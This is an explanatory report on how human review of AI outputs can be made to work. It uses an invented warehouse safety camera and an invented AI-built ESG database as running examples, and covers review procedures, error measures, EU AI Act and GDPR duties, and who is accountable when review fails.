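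When the participants designed their own screens, they grouped answers so they could concentrate on important ones, such as borderline fails. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because these encouraged people to regrade everything. Some gave the AI a human-like or animal character to make the work more enjoyable, but Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias. The workshops recorded experiences and ideas but did not test whether any designs helped people find more errors.

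In a later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors at work for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they disliked the repetition, the lack of contact with students, and not knowing whether their comments changed anything.

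In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments. Tutors particularly valued filtering and sharing conversations. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery, though doubts about their impact remained.

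The tutors also lacked an agreed standard for the assistant's behaviour. One noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can show such disagreements, but someone with authority has to decide what the assistant should do. Similarly, an ESG analyst who has to judge whether a controversy is "serious" needs someone with authority to define the term. These findings come from discussions and questionnaires with eight people, who used the new screen for only about three weeks. The study did not measure error rates.

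### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents plan their own steps and use other software to carry them out, so a reviewer may have to check their actions as well as their final output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers who used agents to write software. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

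The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned the work with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They occasionally watched it work, and they reviewed the result afterwards. The review was harder than checking their own code because they did not know why each line was there, and because every correction could change other parts of the program, so they felt they had to reread everything.

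Many developers relied on shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of information. That is fair, but trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects means developers check its work least where they are least able to notice a mistake. The study reports developers' own accounts of what they did and does not measure how many faults they missed. The interviews also took place in mid-2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks, and longer tasks leave more to review at once.

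The developers' early controls would also suit an ESG data provider. An agent that searches for company reports, extracts figures and updates the database should work on a draft copy, without permission to change published data. Any mistake stays in the draft until someone reviews it. Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight may not be feasible for systems with many interacting agents, which makes such limits more important.

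### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the link between one person and a machine. Professionals learn by consulting each other, and a confident answer from an AI may discourage them from doing so. They also need contact with the developers, who know how the system works, and with the people their decisions affect.

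This argument is theoretical, but it fits the tutors' experience. They were already sharing odd conversations privately before the new screen let them do so. In the warehouse, pickers know that large cartons hide their vests, the supervisor knows which alerts are usually wrong, and the supplier knows how to change the settings. If all three met briefly each month, they could prevent more false alarms than a better alert screen would. ESG analysts could keep a shared list of misleading footnotes and discuss it with the model's developers.

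### A review procedure for the warehouse camera

The first step is to sort detections by how much harm could follow and how soon:

- **A person close to a moving forklift:** a light and an alarm in the cab come on at once, without human approval. The supervisor reviews the event afterwards.
- **No vest in an aisle where forklifts are running:** the supervisor immediately gets an alert with a short clip.
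- **No vest while the forklifts are parked:** the event goes on a list for the end of the shift.

This saves the supervisor's attention for cases where a quick decision matters. It doesn't catch breaches the software misses, so somebody also has to check footage that produced no alert. A small random sample is a weak test. In the earlier example, the software missed five breaches in a week and left 9,707 observations unflagged. A random sample of 500 would contain at least one of those misses only about a quarter of the time. Even if it contained none, there could plausibly be up to about 58 misses that week, in which case the software would be catching only 62% of breaches. The safety manager should therefore also check where misses are likely, such as dark aisles, crowded shifts and images that scored just below the alert threshold.

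Planted tests provide more information for the same effort. While the forklifts are parked, staff walk past the cameras without vests 60 times, in different light and partly behind cartons. If the software detects 57 of the walks, its true detection rate under those conditions is probably between 86% and 98%. The supervisor also needs testing, so the safety manager can add a few old images with known answers to the queue, then tell the supervisor which ones they got right. Supervisors should know about these tests, and the test images must never reach a worker's record.

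Finally, the supervisor must have the authority to stop the forklifts without asking a manager. Pickers and drivers should have it too, because they may see a danger that no camera covers. If stops count against the shift's output target, people will hesitate to make them.

### A review procedure for the ESG database

The data provider cannot check everything equally well, since a full check of its 250 company reports would take 2,500 hours, as calculated earlier. Suppose that 20 of the 200 fields for each company are material, meaning that an error could change a rating or an investor's decision. They might include deaths, injuries and total emissions. The analysts could divide their time like this:

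| What the analysts check | How | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 values in the material fields | Compare each with the linked passage, and check its year, unit and coverage | 200 hours, at 3 minutes each |
| All 1,000 blanks in the material fields | Search the whole report | 250 hours, at 15 minutes each |
| 900 random entries from the other 45,000 | Find the answer without seeing the model's, then compare | 150 hours, at 10 minutes each |

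The total is 600 hours, less than a quarter of the time for the full check, and that includes checking the blanks where a death could have been missed. If 45 of the 900 sampled entries are wrong, the error rate in the other fields is probably between about 4% and 7%. The provider can publish that range so that customers know how far to trust the unchecked data. If most of the errors come from one field, the head of data should stop using the model for that field or have analysts check all of it.

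The analysts also need to look beyond the linked passage for some figures. When they check a figure for deaths, the procedure should require them to search for contractor deaths, even if the linked page seems to confirm the model's answer.

Judgements need a different check because no page contains the right answer. Two analysts should separately rate how serious a controversy is, using written definitions, before seeing the model's rating or each other's. The provider can measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

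kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two analysts each call 30% of cases serious, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance. Agreement on 80% then gives a kappa of 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52, well short of the maximum of 1. When two analysts disagree often, the definition of "serious" probably needs work. A third analyst can settle individual cases, but the provider should keep a record of the disagreement, since customers may want to know which ratings were disputed.

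### Measures to track

Cohen and colleagues measured how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they replaced it with the correct one when it was wrong. Both are better measures of review quality than the override rate, which shows little about whether the overrides were right. An organisation can collect similar figures from planted cases and independent second checks.

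| Measure | How to obtain it | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors caught | Planted errors; independent checks of approved outputs | Lost attention, or errors that reviewers can't see |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly overridden | Planted correct cases; second checks of overrides | Distrust of the AI, or an unclear standard |
| Time per case | The system's log | Rushed approval, or evidence that is hard to find |
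| Misses outside the review queue | Staged walks; unflagged footage; searches of blank fields | A weakness that reviewing alerts or figures cannot fix |
| Time from alert to action | The system's log and the supervisor's notes | Too many alerts, or no authority to act |

These measures are reliable only if the review contains enough errors. A review of 900 figures at a 5% error rate contains only 45 errors, so a catch rate of 60% could be off by about 14 percentage points either way. Planting errors increases the number, but the planted errors should resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch every misplaced decimal point may still miss a figure that covers only one factory when it should cover more. The provider also has to remove the planted errors before publishing the data.

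Time per case is meaningful only alongside the error measures, because a fall may mean that the analysts have become skilled or that they have stopped reading. If the employer makes time per case a target, a fall will probably mean that they have stopped reading.

### When review cannot work

An organisation should not rely on human review if the reviewer has no time to act, no way to tell a wrong output from a right one, or no power to change the result. The same applies if there are more outputs than people can check and the unchecked ones could do serious harm, or if tests show that reviewers cause more harm than they prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight in these conditions can create an illusion of control.

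If thorough testing shows that such a system is reliable enough without a reviewer, the organisation can let it run within fixed limits and monitor the results, as with a forklift's automatic brake. Otherwise, the organisation should use the system for a less consequential task or stop using it.

A supervisor cannot independently confirm the reading of the wristband that infers fatigue from pulse and sweat, so an employer should not use it to send people home without pay. The wristband could still suggest a break to the person wearing it, who knows whether they are tired. Similarly, an analyst cannot confirm an estimated injury rate, so their approval would only make it look checked. The provider should label the rate as an estimate, or leave the field blank if tests on companies with known rates show that the estimates are poor.

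## What does the law require?

EU law places far more duties on the warehouse that uses the camera than on the company that runs the ESG database. The EU's AI rules mainly protect individuals, so they are strictest when software affects someone's job and hardly cover software that collects figures about companies.

| Rule | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work (AI Act) | Suppliers and employers | 2 February 2025 |
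| High-risk rules for listed uses, including worker management (AI Act) | Suppliers and users of the systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (AI Act) | Mainly manufacturers | 2 August 2028 |
| Limits on fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Organisations that make such decisions about people | 25 May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms, through national laws | Countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws |
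| ESG Ratings Regulation | Rating providers operating in the EU | 2 July 2026 |
| Sustainability reporting, with its new, narrower scope | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover | Financial years starting in 2027 |

### How the AI Act decides what is high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and imposes little on most others. One kind of high-risk system is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety assessment. The other kind has a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as marking exams, hiring people and granting public benefits.

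The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the warehouse, the camera supplier is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

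Older systems may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. The rules cover a system that is already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. If the supplier sells its first vest detector in November 2027, another warehouse can install the same design in 2029, and neither the supplier nor the warehouse will have to meet the high-risk rules. Suppliers update vision software often, so whether a system stays exempt depends largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

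### Is the warehouse camera high-risk?

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two entries on employment in Annex III. One covers recruitment. The other covers AI intended for:

- decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal
- allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits
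- monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed official reading of these entries. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission released the draft on 19 May, after missing a February deadline. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not law, but national authorities will use them as a starting point.

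The draft counts adherence to workplace rules as behaviour, and wearing a vest in the forklift aisles is a workplace rule. But it excludes systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" for medical or safety reasons, or to protect property. The classification of the camera therefore depends on what happens to its alerts:

| How the site uses the camera | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
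| A light warns the person in the aisle, and the employer receives nothing | No | The system serves only safety |
| The supervisor gets alerts and can stop the forklifts; the safety manager uses a log without names to move the walkway | No | The system still serves only safety |
| Confirmed breaches go on workers' records and count in appraisals | Yes | The system helps evaluate workers' behaviour |
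| The software also times breaks or compares pickers' speed | Yes | The system monitors behaviour and performance |

A record of named breaches that leads only to extra safety training is harder to classify. The Act says "monitor and evaluate", which the European Commission reads as covering systems that do either, but a supplier could argue in court that its camera only monitors and so is not covered.

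The supervisor's approval does not change the system's classification. According to the draft, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and a system can "make decisions" even when a person formally takes them, if that person relies significantly on its output. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a supplier can't use that oversight as a reason to avoid the high-risk label.

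Providers can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but they must document their reasons. A system that profiles people can never be exempted, according to the legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated assessment of a person's reliability or behaviour, so software that totals each picker's breaches probably could not be exempted.

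An employer also can't avoid the rules by buying a "safety" camera and using it for appraisals. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the site manager later decides that breaches will count in appraisals, the warehouse could become legally responsible for documenting and assessing software it did not write. Splitting the job between two products doesn't avoid the rules either, because the draft treats a vest detector and a separate appraisal program as one system if they jointly influence decisions about workers.

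If the detector is connected to a forklift's brakes, different rules apply because the software becomes part of a machine. The July 2026 amendment removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What the supplier and the employer must do

If the camera is high-risk, the supplier has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lets the supplier build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

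- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The supplier of the vest detector would have to explain, for example, that cartons can hide vests from the camera. It would also have to make sure the supervisor can dismiss an alert before it reaches a worker's record. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person by their face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This rule does not apply to a camera that only looks for vests.

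The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. These requirements overlap with two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight, the power to act and the knowledge to recognise a risk. However, Article 26 sets no limit on workload and does not address the conflict facing a supervisor who also has to keep orders moving. The duty of "support" might cover both, but the word is vague.

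The employer must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Log entries don't have to include the images, so the warehouse could still delete pictures after a day, as the pickers might want.

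An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before switching on a high-risk system. This is weaker than a duty to consult them, but the EU's 1989 Framework Directive on workplace safety, which countries have written into their national laws, fills part of the gap. It requires employers to consult workers on how new technology will affect their health and safety, to combat risks at source, and to put collective protection before individual protection, which generally means using a barrier before a vest. These duties already apply, ahead of 2027, to any camera, whether or not it is high-risk.

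Workers will have some remedies of their own. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the Act, lists the rights to complain to the national authority and to receive an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. Fines for breaching most duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Emotion recognition and fatigue

The AI Act bans some workplace systems. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that nobody may sell or use AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

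The law firm Freshfields notes that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture or typing style. Under the Commission's guidelines on the ban, physical states such as fatigue and pain do not count as emotions. The safety exception is also narrow under the guidelines, and general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for it.

An employer may be allowed to use the wristband to detect tiredness but not stress, even though the software infers both from the same pulse and sweat signals. The tiredness reading can also become high-risk if the employer uses it to judge performance or to send workers home without pay, because pay is one of the terms of a working relationship. An emotion-recognition system allowed under the safety exception is still on the high-risk list.

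The ban has been in force longer than the Act's other rules for workplaces. Even so, a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already limits decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Dismissing a worker would qualify, and cutting a large share of their shifts probably would too.

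Three exceptions apply: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Consent is rarely a safe basis at work, because a worker who fears losing their job is not free to refuse.

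An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone just click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It is harder to say what happens when one company produces a score and another acts on it.

The EU's Court of Justice answered this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

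The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank could not. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The judgment could matter for worker management. Suppose a supplier's software gives each agency picker a monthly "safety score", and the staffing agency stops offering shifts to anyone who scores below 60. If the agency nearly always follows the score, producing it may count as making the decision, so the supplier can no longer assume that it only provides information.

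The test measures how much people rely on a score, not how good their decisions are. If a manager regularly overrides the score for bad reasons, it is harder to argue that the agency relies on it strongly. The court studies showed that frequent overrides are poor evidence of careful review, so an organisation could satisfy this test without helping anyone.

Fund managers may rely just as heavily on an ESG rating, but the rated company has no rights under Article 22, because the GDPR protects only people.

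### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive (EU 2024/2831) has the EU's most detailed rules on human review at work. It covers digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps, that use automated systems to organise paid work by individuals. Its rules on oversight and review protect self-employed people as well as employees.

Platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee automated systems and override the systems' decisions. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing so, a safeguard that Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act lack. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change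 the system or stop using it.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask the platform to review it. The platform must give a properly reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

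The directive also has safety rules, which apply to platform workers with an employment relationship. Platforms must assess whether their automated systems could cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and take preventive measures. They may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. An example would be a delivery app that sets times riders can meet only by jumping red lights.

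EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law, and the Commission can take those that are late to court. A directive does not generally bind a private company until a country has written it into national law, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A rider's rights therefore depend on whether the country they work in has passed its law, and on what that law requires.

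The invented warehouse is not a platform, so its employees get none of these rights, even if it monitors them as closely as a platform would. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general.

### ESG ratings and the data behind them

Scoring companies on ESG is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Annex III is an exhaustive list, and ESG scoring is not on it. The closest entry covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies. The European Commission says, for example, that a system that assesses a company's credit from its balance sheet and financial statements is not high-risk, as long as it is not intended to evaluate people's personal finances. An ESG model that reads company reports is even further from the list. This would change if someone adapted the model to assess individuals for a listed purpose,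 such as screening candidates for a board.

One general duty in the AI Act does apply to both the data provider and the warehouse. Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it sensibly. The July 2026 amendment makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

The ESG Ratings Regulation applies to companies that issue ratings in the EU, with some exceptions. These providers need authorisation or another form of approval from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, which also supervises them. They must use rigorous, systematic and independent methods that they can justify, and review those methods at least once a year. ESMA can fine a provider up to 10% of its annual turnover.

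The regulation also requires rating providers to disclose any use of AI in collecting data or producing ratings, including its current limitations and risks. This disclosure helps investors ask better questions, but a provider could comply with a general warning that language models sometimes make mistakes. The regulation does not require providers to disclose error rates, the share of figures a person has checked, or the number of errors those checks found. Providers could disclose all three voluntarily, which would be much more informative to customers than a general warning.

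The invented ESG database probably falls outside this regulation, which excludes raw ESG data that contains no score or rating and has not been modelled or analysed to produce one. The model could therefore misread a figure for tonnes of greenhouse gas, and the database provider would have no duty to disclose that it uses AI. A rating provider that buys the figure is subject to the regulation, but it may not know how the database obtained it. Until the law changes, customers have to address this in their contracts, for example by requiring the database provider to report the results of its sample checks.

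### Company reports and their auditors

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive sets out which companies must publish sustainability information. The EU sharply narrowed the directive's scope in 2026. For financial years starting in 2027, it covers companies with more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Some large listed companies, banks and insurers have had to report since the 2024 financial year, but countries may exempt those below the new thresholds from reporting for 2025 and 2026.

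The company that owns the invented warehouse has only 500 employees, so the directive does not require it to publish an injury rate. It may still publish one if a customer or a bank asks. The narrower scope saves smaller companies a considerable cost, but ESG data providers will have to estimate more figures or rely on voluntary reports that may not have been audited.

Companies that do report must follow common standards. The first set, from 2023, required companies to disclose the number of deaths from work-related injuries and ill health, including deaths among other workers on their sites. That would cover the contractor in the footnote. Companies also had to calculate their accident rate per million hours worked, not per 200,000.

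An auditor or another approved body has to check the report, but only to the level of "limited assurance". The auditor does enough work to say that nothing suggests the report is materially wrong. For financial statements, auditors give "reasonable assurance", a positive opinion based on more testing. The EU planned to move sustainability reports to that level but dropped the idea in the 2026 changes. Limited assurance may catch an accident rate that does not match the company's own log, but it is much less likely to reveal an injury that the site never recorded.

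### The UK and the United States

Neither the UK nor the US has a general law like the EU's AI Act. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the national version of the GDPR's Article 22. Organisations can now make significant decisions without human involvement in more situations, if they inform the person and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. ESG rating providers will need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority from June 2028. In the US, federal safety law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, whatever technology they use, but most rules on AI in employment come from the states. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers about certain uses of AI. California's privacy rules will cover many automated employment decisions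 from January 2027. Under those rules, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted climate-reporting rules in 2024, but suspended them during a court challenge and stopped defending them in 2025.

### Does the law require oversight that works?

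*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argued in 2021 that requiring human oversight by law can make a flawed system look safe. People often fail to provide the oversight expected of them, yet their presence reassures everyone else. The paper proposed that public agencies first be required to show evidence that their form of oversight works.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness does not ensure that they will catch errors. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must find, or requires the employer to measure it. According to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, providers of systems for worker management assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Oversight could therefore look complete on paper if a supplier added a dismiss button,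 a stop button and a page on automation bias to its product, and the employer trained its supervisors for an afternoon.

The best reply is that the Act requires oversight to be effective, which takes more than a button. Oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain after other safeguards, such as the requirements on accuracy and data quality. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures and describe the provider's tests, including how it measured compliance with the relevant high-risk requirements, which include Article 14. A regulator could therefore ask the camera supplier to show that supervisors caught planted errors. If self-assessment proves too weak, the Commission can bring in outside assessors without a new law.

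Lawmakers also have a good reason not to set a single pass mark. As the earlier calculations showed, the same catch rate can improve one system and make another worse. Technical standards can set tests for a particular kind of product more easily than a law that covers uses as different as exams and forklifts.

This reply is convincing about what regulators could demand, but less so about what they will get. The documentation describes the system before it goes on sale, usually as used by the supplier's own test users. It does not show how well a tired supervisor reviews the system's decisions in a particular warehouse a year later. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system, but not to test the reviewer. The Platform Work Directive comes closer to requiring such a test, because platforms must keep evaluating how automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives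 taking part. But a platform can complete that evaluation without measuring how many wrong decisions its reviewers let through.

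## Who is accountable when review fails?

When a bad output gets through review, the people who chose the system, decided where to use it and set the reviewer's workload should answer for those choices, even though the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. An organisation needs to decide who is accountable for what before anything goes wrong.

Suppose that on a dark evening shift in the invented warehouse, the camera software correctly alerts the supervisor to a picker without a vest. The image is murky and most of the evening's alerts have been false, so the supervisor dismisses this one too. A minute later, a reversing forklift breaks the picker's leg.

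### Cause, blame and accountability

The supervisor helped cause the injury, since stopping the forklifts would have prevented it. So did whoever left the aisle badly lit, and whoever decided against a barrier.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which requires fault as well as a causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most philosophers accept for moral responsibility: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. Under the second condition, a supervisor who could not make out the picker in the image has a reasonable excuse, but one who dismissed the alert without looking does not.

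Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person or organisation must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum" that can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose penalties. The forum might be a court, a regulator or the injured picker's union. Someone can be accountable without being at fault. The site manager has to explain the accident because of the job they hold, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

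Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996, and all of them could arise when review fails. So many people may have contributed to an accident that nobody's share is clear, a problem known as "many hands". The software supplier may treat errors as inevitable, managers may blame the computer, and the supplier's terms may disclaim liability for a product it still owns.

### The moral crumple zone

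Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A clogged filter had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running. When the cooling system failed, a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. The operators did make a mistake, but newspapers put "human error" in the headline and didn't discuss the control room's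 design until the final paragraphs.

Elish also describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced this plane's. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. That definition leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can fail after a handover, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly.

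In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it, and that the operators could not see the fault. By contrast, the warehouse supervisor saw the alert, and the public will hear of the accident the same evening. Elish chose a few famous accidents and looked mainly at American news coverage, so the paper explains how operators come to take the blame but not how often they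 do.

According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, operators also do much of the unseen work of correcting errors before they cause harm, while people credit the AI with being reliable. If the supervisor catches 200 false alarms and then misses one real danger, people may remember only the miss.

### Does oversight protect the people in charge?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveys 41 policy documents and concludes that requiring human oversight shifts responsibility from agency leaders and software suppliers to front-line staff. The requirement also lets an agency defend a system in two incompatible ways. For example, Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received, but answered criticism by calling the algorithm a "second opinion" for staff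 to review.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial-recognition software matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to introduce the system. That seems right, but it does not excuse an investigator who trusts such a system, because more than one party can be responsible.

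Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not settle whether an organisation should use a system at all, and could make its use harder to question. If the supervisor never made a mistake, the site manager would find it easier to defend using the camera to time people's breaks. Green therefore wants agencies to publish their reasons for using an algorithm and to get public approval before they start. An employer could do something similar by publishing its reasons for using the camera and seeking the agreement of workers' representatives.

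There are still good reasons to name a responsible person. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) argues that a clear link between people and the effects of their decisions encourages them to consider those effects in advance. *Let Me Take Over* argues that the public will trust a technology only if the people and organisations behind it have to answer for what it does. Naming someone also gives those affected a person to challenge. The man arrested in Detroit sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone on a facial-recognition match alone.

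These arguments about incentives are not based on measurements. Fear of blame can backfire, as can a duty to justify every override. The case for named responsibility is strongest for people who can change the system. The site manager, if threatened with blame, can improve the lighting, but the supervisor may only become more anxious.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to specify how much control people need before they can fairly be held responsible for an automated system. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two conditions that a system must meet.

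**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures only because the wolves usually stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink.

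The same reasoning can extend accountability from an operator to a designer. Users should check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible. If the supplier hid the camera's weakness in poor light, the supervisor could not have made the check.

Both conditions suggest practical tests for the two invented cases:

| | Warehouse camera | ESG database |
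|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Staff walk past wearing a vest, without one, and with a vest hidden behind a carton. Only the second walk should produce an alert | The provider adds a contractor's death to a footnote in a copy of a report. The model's figure should rise by one |
| Tracing | Someone at the site knows that cartons and poor light cause errors, and can move the camera or add lights | Someone at the provider knows that the model overlooks footnotes, and can stop using it for deaths |

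The tests should cover the people as well as the software, because in the accident the software tracked the danger correctly and the forklifts still kept moving.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent may respond perfectly to the reasons of the people closest to it while failing those further away. The camera, for example, might track the site manager's reasons but not the pickers'. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends, so passing both tests does not make the camera fair.

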